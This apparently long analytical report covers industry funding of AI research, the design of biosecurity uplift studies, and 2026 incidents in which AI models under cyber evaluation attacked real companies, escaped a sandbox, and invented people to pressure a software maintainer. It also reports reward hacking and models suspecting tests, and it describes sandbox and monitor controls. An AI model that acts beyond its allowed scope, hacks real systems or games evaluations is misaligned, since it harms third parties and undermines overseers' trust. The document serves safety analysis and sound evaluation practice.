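Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their employees. They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but a reader could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' disclosure rules covered.

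The money and collaboration went to relatively few people. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had company ties, and the 10% of authors with the most support received 79% of all support, measured in years. About a third of the academic editors also had ties. Allowing for anonymous reviewers, the study estimated that only one article in five had no company ties among its authors, editors or reviewers.

This definition of a tie is broad enough to include having written a paper with a Microsoft employee a few years earlier, even if the new article is about Facebook. The study also didn't test whether the articles' findings were biased. The closest it came was an analysis of topics, which found that company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. Companies may have steered researchers towards studying users, or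 funded people who already preferred that subject.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues identified funders from the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The sample omits NeurIPS, another major AI conference, because the database didn't cover it. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or charitable funding and 2% of those with none. This may simply be because companies fund the strongest laboratories. But even if every funded paper is accurate, company money will influence which ideas other researchers build on.

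*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) checked 58,687 papers on language processing, the field behind chatbots, for authors with company affiliations. It found at least one such author in 27.65% of the papers, and in more than a third of those from 2024. The study counted every company affiliation as a conflict of interest but didn't test whether it changed the findings. Its method would also miss university researchers funded by company grants, the usual arrangement in commissioned research.

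A comparison like Cochrane's would need many studies of similar questions, some funded by companies and some not. If half of the independent studies favoured the company, the comparison would need roughly 200 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in drug trials. The AI Safety Fund's later round paid for 11 projects, on subjects too different to compare. For now, there are too few AI studies to detect a moderate bias statistically, so companies and their critics will have to judge each study individually.

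### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election studies

Meta and a group of academics studied how Facebook and Instagram affected democracy around the 2020 US election. Anyone planning a joint study at an AI company can learn from how they divided control. This account comes from Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 paper, which criticizes the project.

Two academics who already had ties to Meta led the outside team. They could choose colleagues only from people who had taken part in Social Science One, an earlier Meta programme for sharing data. The academics worked with Meta's researchers and could suggest questions, but Meta had to approve the design of every experiment.

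Meta also controlled the platforms and the data, and its record gave outsiders some reason to worry about this. Researchers in Social Science One had waited almost two years for data, and several papers appeared before anyone discovered that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but outside researchers had no other source to check the data against.

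Michael Wagner, who oversaw the election project as an independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission". This is a judgement about who held power, and it doesn't mean that the findings were wrong. An honest team can do good work with a company's permission, but readers will never see the experiments the company refused to allow.

The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, and cited this as assurance that they had hidden no results. But one of the studies disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare these measures to fitting air filters to factories only while someone is measuring the pollution. Reviewers and editors didn't know about the measures when they assessed the work.

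Meta may have had a good reason for the measures, since leaving harmful content online during an election for the sake of an experiment would be hard to defend. But readers needed to know about them, because the platform had less harmful content during the study than it normally did. A similar problem could arise in a study of a chatbot, because its developer can change its safeguards overnight. Researchers should ask the company for a dated list of every change it makes to the product during the study, and publish the list with the results.

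### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. beSpacific and Briefly carry excerpts from the article, *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Its main claims came from four anonymous sources, who said the change had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team.

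One of them was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". An economist who had worked with OpenAI told *Wired* anonymously that the company was increasingly publishing work that glorified its own technology.

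OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. It described the team's work as rigorous analysis of how people use AI and how AI affects the economy, including benefits and disruption. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, had written to staff about research on "hard subjects" in a memo that Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* quotes. Kwon wrote that he didn't oppose discussing them, but that OpenAI should also build solutions, because it puts AI into the world and people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes.

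Kwon's position is reasonable if it means that OpenAI should work on the problems its researchers find, but it would be harmful if findings had to wait until the company had a solution to announce. For example, an economist might show that AI is leaving fewer jobs for new graduates long before anyone knows what to do about it. OpenAI could answer the allegation by listing the economic studies its team had started, finished and published, with a reason for each one it dropped.

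The dispute is about employees, whose work a company is entitled to direct, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would treat outside grantees the same way. It still matters indirectly to grantees, because OpenAI scores proposals for research on teenagers partly on how well they complement its internal agenda. Cunningham now works at METR, which assesses OpenAI's models. METR mentions his former job on its staff page, *Tom Cunningham*, and should also do so in any report on OpenAI that he helps write, since a dispute with a former employer can affect a researcher's judgement just as a grant can.

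### The case for using company money

Researchers can't study some questions without a company's help. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want a complete separation between industry and universities, because companies can supply data that researchers couldn't otherwise get and can apply findings to their products.

Researchers also need the money. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a planned study of how people's brains respond to working with AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper. If companies stopped funding outside research, studies of people would probably be affected most. Several interviewees doubted that industry research was neutral, but they also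 valued companies' data and skilled researchers. Most participants were connected to one conference, so the sample is weak evidence of how common these opinions are.

Disclosure lets readers judge a study with its funding in mind. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the main association for language-processing research doesn't require authors to declare competing interests, and suggest a simple declaration when a paper is submitted. Voluntary disclosure is less reliable. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 authors of a prominent article on AI policy had undisclosed for-profit affiliations, among them a vice president at Meta. A note later added to the article acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name the companies. Disclosure also doesn't reveal which studies a company chose not to fund.

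Preregistration makes it harder to change a question after seeing the answer, and critics can compare the plan with the final paper even if researchers didn't follow it. Among the 409 industry-sponsored trials, however, results favoured the sponsor in 90% of those with a publicly available protocol and 84% of those without one. The second group contained only 50 trials, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that publishing a protocol made favourable results less common. A company can still choose and preregister a question that is likely to produce a favourable answer.

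Journals can also accept a study for publication before anyone knows its results. This protects unwelcome findings, as long as the company hasn't already run the analysis privately. An AI company that joins such a study should state in writing whether its staff have looked at the relevant data.

Some assessors refuse payment, including METR for its risk assessments and Transluce for its pilot at OpenAI. They have no fee to lose, but they can still lose a company's goodwill, and the company controls their access. The company would have less influence over them if it had to give a public reason for ending that access.

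### Is philanthropic money more independent?

Donors can pay for research without giving AI companies any say over the grant, but some of their money depends on the value of those companies. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. Redwood was one of the two organisations OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a forecast by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that wealth from AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. The forecast covers all kinds of giving, not only research on AI risks. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what investors think those companies are worth.

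Funding from a donor who owns shares in an AI company creates a weaker dependence than a grant from the company itself. The donor can't delete a paragraph from a report or cut off access to a model, and one critical study of a chatbot is unlikely to do much to the share price. The conflict is more serious when research threatens the whole industry. If a study persuaded governments to halt the training of more powerful models, for instance, it could reduce the donor's wealth and the budget of every organisation the donor supports. Funding might also fall when people need the research most, because a serious AI accident could lower share prices while raising new questions.

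Donors who own AI shares can reduce their conflict of interest by selling the shares and setting aside the cash for research, or by paying for several years of research in advance. They can also publish their holdings and let people without AI shares choose the projects. Evaluators could seek money from governments and from donors whose wealth comes from other industries. Anthropic already requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company. It could also ask them to publish how much of their funding comes from people who hold Anthropic equity.

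## Designing a study that can answer the question

An honest, independently funded study is of little use if it measures the wrong thing or includes too few people. The best-documented examples come from biology, where the Frontier Model Forum has helped pay for a written test of models' virology knowledge and an eight-week laboratory experiment with novices. On the written test, a leading model outscored nearly all the specialists. In the laboratory, novices with access to the leading models were no more likely to complete all the core tasks than novices with only the internet.

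### Start from the decision

Before choosing a method, the company should write down which results would change what it does. For example, it might decide to tighten its safeguards if a model triples the number of novices who can complete a dangerous procedure. The researchers can then work out whom to recruit, what to count as success and how many people they need.

Anthropic set such thresholds for a trial of Claude Opus 4, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed this as the only human uplift trial that any of seven leading developers had reported. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that people with only the internet scored 25%, while the threshold for significant additional risk was five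 times the baseline, or 125%. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores, so readers can't tell whether any group could have reached the threshold.

The company also needs to decide what to do if the result is unclear. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help a novice build a weapon, although it had not shown that the model would. Under that rule, a study that finds no uplift should change the decision only if it is precise enough to exclude a dangerous amount.

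One way to find a sensible threshold is to ask experts how they would react to hypothetical results. Parry, Williams and colleagues did this with biologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median respondent put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage at 0.3%. The median rose to 0.7% when respondents were asked to suppose that a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A company could ask its own safety staff the same kind of question before paying for a study, and it should fund something else if no plausible result would change their minds.

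### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test with support from the AI Safety Fund. The test's questions are requests for help with practical problems in virology lab work. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, it has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images. SecureBio meant the questions to be relevant to real work and impossible to answer by searching the internet.

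In the recommended format, each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model must select all the true ones and no others. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000.

Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. To set a human baseline, SecureBio had experts answer questions they hadn't seen, with 15 to 30 minutes for each. They could use any resources except AI and their colleagues. They averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-specialties. The low score suggests that the questions are hard and the marking is strict, but experts would also score badly if they disagreed with the answer key. Anyone commissioning a test like this should ask for a sample of the experts' wrong answers and have a second panel judge whether the key was right.

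OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the test in early 2025, and developers still use the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, places the Beam model among the highest scorers. Comparisons between reports need care. The Beam report used only questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. It counts 279 questions in the full test rather than 322, and 172 of the 279 need images, which leaves 107. With so few questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points in either direction, so a small lead over another model may be due to chance.

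### What a high score shows

Epoch AI argues that these tests are more informative when models do badly. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory problems is unlikely to help anyone solve them, but one that answers them well might still be of little help to an amateur, who also needs equipment, materials and manual skill. Epoch AI still considers the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than two other common tests, because it covers practical knowledge that people rarely write down. It also thinks sceptics may exaggerate the importance of manual skill.

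There was already some reason to doubt that high scores meant real danger. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that GPT-4 correctly answered 60–75% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Yet in earlier studies, people with access to various models did not do significantly better than people with only the internet. Multiple-choice questions also supply the possible answers, while someone planning an attack has to work out what to ask.

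When models scored below the experts, companies could use the tests to show that a model was safe. Leading models now outscore the experts, so companies need other evidence to decide how much a model would help a novice, though they can still use the tests to track progress or compare models.

The Forum also supported a benchmark on bacterial threats by Nemesys Insights. Its roughly 1,000 prompts follow the stages of an attack, so a developer can see where a model would help most and put safeguards there. When the Forum described the project, the benchmark was awaiting a security review before publication. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) calls the framework an important step towards realistic scenarios but criticises it for lacking an explicit scale for how serious a model's help is. Without one, a developer might score a correct textbook definition the same as a correct answer to a difficult practical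 question. *ABC-Bench* (2026) similarly recommends covering the steps from an idea to actual harm. It also recommends testing models with the tools they would have in practice and specifying human baselines precisely.

### Giving novices the same questions

A study can get closer to the harm without a laboratory by measuring what people achieve with a model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of computer-based tasks. Some novices could use several leading models, and others could use only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

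On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%. Across all the tasks, novices' odds of a right answer were 4.16 times higher with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study describes this odds ratio as AI making novices 4.16 times more accurate, but their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. This is still a large effect, but a company whose threshold is a fourfold increase would need to know whether a reported figure compares odds or accuracy.

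The study also shows how small choices affect a result. In one virology task, the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper, and novices with AI did no better than those without (53.4% against 58.2%). The researchers think this happened because finding the paper would have been a large part of the task. They had also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions. The study had 57 participants, but only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, each alternating between working with and without AI. A company that wants to know how different kinds of novice would perform needs more than ten participants.

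On many tasks, the models alone scored higher than novices who used them. Testing only the models would therefore have overstated what the novices could do, though it might better predict what they could do after a year's practice with AI.

### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, tested whether AI helps novices do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial and confirms that it was funded by the Frontier Model Forum, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although the Forum had described the board in advance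 as independent.

The researchers recruited people in the Boston area through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Participants had to be adults with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. They received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing. Of the 153 who took part, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so although they were novices in the laboratory, they were not a cross-section of the public.

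An independent statistician assigned them at random to two groups:

- The internet group had 76 people, who could use search engines, videos and scientific papers but not AI. The researchers blocked chatbots, AI summaries in search results, and messaging.
- The AI group had 77 people with the same resources and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

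Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants also did a warm-up task with pipettes and a final task on measuring RNA.

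Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the groups' work. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of people in each group who completed all three core tasks. People who dropped out counted as not having completed them.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the individual tasks:

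| Task | With AI and internet | With internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Using pipettes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The bottom row shows the main result. Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759). None of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant either, although the one for growing cells came close. Participants with AI also grew their cells successfully about six days sooner.

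After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI somewhat reducing novices' chances of success or more than doubling them. Because the researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance, it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it uses far more of the data. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

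The participants' records help explain why the models' strong test scores didn't lead to more success in the lab. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences, a mistake that novices would struggle to notice. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. But heavier AI users were no more successful at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much.

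The trial differed from a real attempt in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The laboratory was already set up and stocked, and some tasks were simpler than the real procedures, so novices might have got further than they would in a real attempt. On the other hand, a determined person could spend much longer than eight weeks and learn to use AI better. The trial also tested only novices, and a model that does little for an undergraduate might help a trained biologist much more.

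After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the amount of virus that counted as success because they had given participants too little material to reach the original target. They did this before learning who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new target to favour one side. They also disclosed the change so that readers could judge it.

### How many people the trial needed

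The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They needed about 75 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large, and they recruited that many. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and so few people succeeded that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

Suppose the company cares about a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%. A common approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

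n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). This gives 7.84 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 317 people per group. A slightly fuller formula gives 320, so the trial would have needed roughly 640 people in total.

The trial used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement and needs fewer people than a two-sided test. The table gives the approximate number of people needed in each group for both tests, assuming 80% power and a starting rate of 6.6%.

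| Effect of AI | Success rate with AI | People per group, two-sided test | People per group, one-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9.9% | 1,090 | 860 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | 320 | 250 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | 100 | 80 |

With 76 or 77 people per group, the trial had a good chance of detecting a tripling but would probably have missed a doubling. Hong and colleagues similarly calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but does not rule out a substantial one. About 50 people per group would be enough for a company that would act only on a fivefold increase, such as from 5% to 25%, but this trial should not reassure a company that would act on a doubling.

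The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate a trial with 640 people would cost about $8 million. The real figure would probably be lower, because most of the costs are fixed.

Researchers can also use cheaper methods to make a study more sensitive. They can choose tasks that about half the participants will complete, since very hard tasks produce few successes to compare. They can also count progress through intermediate steps, as Active Site did, provided they name those steps in advance as a main outcome. But these measures are less direct evidence of harm, because someone who completes nine of ten steps has not produced a virus.

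A larger pilot study would help researchers avoid unrealistic assumptions about how many people will succeed, as would forecasts collected early enough. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people about the trial after it had begun. The median virologist predicted that 30% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, which were too high but much closer to the actual rates. Planning for the superforecasters' numbers would have required about 200 people per group, even with the one-sided test and 80% power. The virologists knew the techniques well, which may have made it harder for them to imagine how a beginner would struggle.

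Forecasts also show whether a result tells people anything new. When 65 of the respondents learned the outcome, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Results about last year's models

The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the trial ended. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

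The gap matters because later models may help more. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that Anthropic's own tests of a newer model, Fable 5, found it could give someone trying to make a biological weapon "significant uplift". Those tests don't contradict the laboratory trial, because the two used different models. But a developer that cited the trial as evidence about Fable 5 would be relying on a result from models about a year older.

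Developers' contributions to the trial are easier to see than what they did with the result. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with the design or operations. Anthropic had also said in the Claude Opus 4 system card that it was funding longer studies of how laboratory skills affect biological risk. But it introduced the stricter protections for that model a month before the trial began, so the result couldn't have influenced that decision. A developer that cites the trial now should name the models and explain why the finding applies to its own model. It should also give the interval with the main result, because "no significant uplift" alone would mislead a reader who doesn't know how small the trial was.

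One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases. Companies would keep using quick benchmarks for each model, and the trials would show how well the benchmarks predict what people can do. If companies needed evidence more often, a standing trial could keep recruiting participants and give them each new model as it appeared, which would be cheaper than starting again each time. Staffing is the harder problem, since setting up the first trial took four people more than a year.

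This arrangement works best when a company can reverse its decision. If a trial reveals a danger three months after release, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers. It can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, so it should get the evidence before releasing one.

Companies can also prepare for bad results while a study is under way. The co-author notes that safeguards take months to develop and advises companies to build them before a trial shows an urgent need. A company therefore needs one threshold for starting work on a safeguard and a higher one for switching it on.

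Some of the delay came after the last session. The researchers had written their analysis code before learning who was in which group, which should save time in any trial. A funder could ask for the main result within weeks and set a deadline for the security review.

### Matching the test to the claim

OpenAI and Anthropic have published advice on designing tests of models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is mainly about tests of agents. It advises evaluators to say first what kind of claim they want to support, because each kind needs a different set-up. Test results depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after mistakes.

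| Claim | Set-up that can support it |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | The best tools, harness and budget that a capable user would reasonably have |
| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of them |
| The safeguards will hold | The strongest credible attack that the relevant kind of attacker could afford |

A company that tests a model with a weak set-up can mistake a low score for evidence that the model is harmless. In one cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and the score was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends calling a score that is still rising a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the cost per success where possible, since an attack that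 works one time in 50 is still dangerous if each attempt costs a few dollars.

The playbook lists five problems that can distort a score:

- **Reward hacking.** The model finds a shortcut that earns credit without doing the task. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers removed the successes that came from shortcuts, the estimate fell to about six.
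- **Refusals.** In one of their virology tests, Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero, which combines the model's knowledge with the strength of its safeguards.
- **Contamination.** The answers are in the training data or online. This can also happen with people. A few of the novices in the same study found some of the questions from two public tests on the internet.
- **Broken problems.** The task has a wrong answer key, missing files or unclear instructions.
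- **Sandbagging.** Apollo Research found no sign of deliberate underperformance in GPT-5.5's answers, but in 52% of the samples the model's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test. That makes the good result less reassuring.

When evaluators test its models' abilities, OpenAI also asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool. This makes sense for a test of what OpenAI's customers can do. But someone misusing the model could build a different harness, so evaluators should be free to try several.

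The playbook does not cover how to test a model's inclination to misbehave, as opposed to its abilities, and it offers little help with studying how a long conversation affects a distressed person. Anthropic's guidance for its wellbeing grants is more useful for that second kind of study. Anthropic asks researchers to separate mild cases from severe ones and to score different qualities separately, since a single score could hide dangerous advice in a warm reply. Researchers should also test the product people use, because a model may behave differently in a consumer chatbot than when a programmer connects to it directly.

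Many wellbeing tests use a second AI model as the grader. Anthropic advises reporting how often the grader's marks match those of human experts, and not letting a model grade itself or a closely related model. Researchers should also repeat each test and average the scores, because the same model can answer the same question differently. If all the leading models get nearly full marks, the test is too easy to show which of them is safer.

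As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 different cases for complex conversations and at least 1,000 for single questions. These samples are large enough to measure common faults but not rare ones. If a model passes all 100 conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. For a product with a million such conversations a month, that would be up to 30,000 failures. A company that worries about rare disasters should commission many more cases or have experts search for the conditions in which the model fails.

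Most of these conversations will have simulated users, often with another model playing the person in distress. Anthropic asks researchers to explain how such users may differ from real ones and, where possible, to check them against real patterns of use. Outside researchers can rarely do this alone because the company holds the records. A company that funds a wellbeing test should therefore also offer to compare the simulated users with its own usage data in a way that protects privacy.

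## Keeping the research itself from doing harm

A well-designed study can still do harm if the model acts outside the test, a published finding helps an attacker, or a volunteer is left worse off. The first of these risks drew the most attention in 2026, when several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during external testing.

### Tests that reached real systems

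The security firm Irregular ran most of these tests. They were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the test machines were online.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving real systems, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious, a Claude model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database. Another model published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. A third broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded the target was real.

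OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that one of its models had exploited a real website, again because of a shared name. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation. Irregular's spokesperson told ComplexDiscovery that the cause was the one Anthropic had described. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test by Irregular, according to Willison (2026).

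The experience of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, matters to anyone who commissions similar work. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, which AISI had deliberately given internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside their task, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

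### Who was responsible

Irregular built the environments for its tests, and Anthropic wrote the prompt that told Claude it was offline. Anthropic blames the error on a misunderstanding between the two. Either could have caught it by checking the connections before the tests or watching the logs during them. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible rule for any company that commissions such tests, because the company can withhold a model that lacks safeguards until the tester shows that the environment is sealed.

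Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the clash of names to human error. The firm also says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations. A developer that wants results so quickly leaves little time to check the set-up and should accept part of the blame for what the tester misses.

Checking afterwards is difficult too. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so a reviewer who read a small sample would probably find nothing. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. Anthropic had started looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and the office of Rep. Casar,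 a US congressman, complained in a letter to the company that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

AISI configured its own test and accepts that its choices contributed. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to the agent within the permitted limits.

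The models' behaviour was also part of the problem. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure, since the models believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September and now thinks the models were biased towards reading real systems as simulated and were reckless in pursuing the task. METR agreed to spend at least eight weeks investigating. In October, AISI and Anthropic published further analyses of the attack on the software project. When Anthropic replayed the test from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI found that Mythos 5 kept going even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

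Clearer instructions would therefore help, but they can't be the main protection. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

### What stopped and what resumed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. By 31 August it had restarted both internal and outside tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets conditions for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

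- The test runs in a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, so that the evaluator can fix any weakness it finds.
- The evaluator confirms that the task has a solution, because agents with an impossible task tend to look for one elsewhere.
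- The prompt states the targets, permitted actions and limits.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access." If someone has misconfigured the machine so that it can reach the internet, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and the model may mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

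The monitor needs to watch more than the model's reasoning. In Anthropic's tests on the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious software, because it treated Mythos 5's repeated claims to be in a simulation as true.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and promised a white paper on safe testing. OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests from outside testers for internet access or lowered safeguards. METR scanned its own evaluations and reported in August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

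Irregular argues that tests without internet access are less realistic, since real attackers use it. A company that blocks access in every test may therefore underestimate what its model can do. Anthropic will consider internet access for an unreleased model if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. A list of permitted sites would be safer than open access, but it would not have prevented the attack by AISI's agent if the list had included the site hosting the targeted software project.

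### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that OpenAI ran itself. They escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, whereas Irregular's machines were connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

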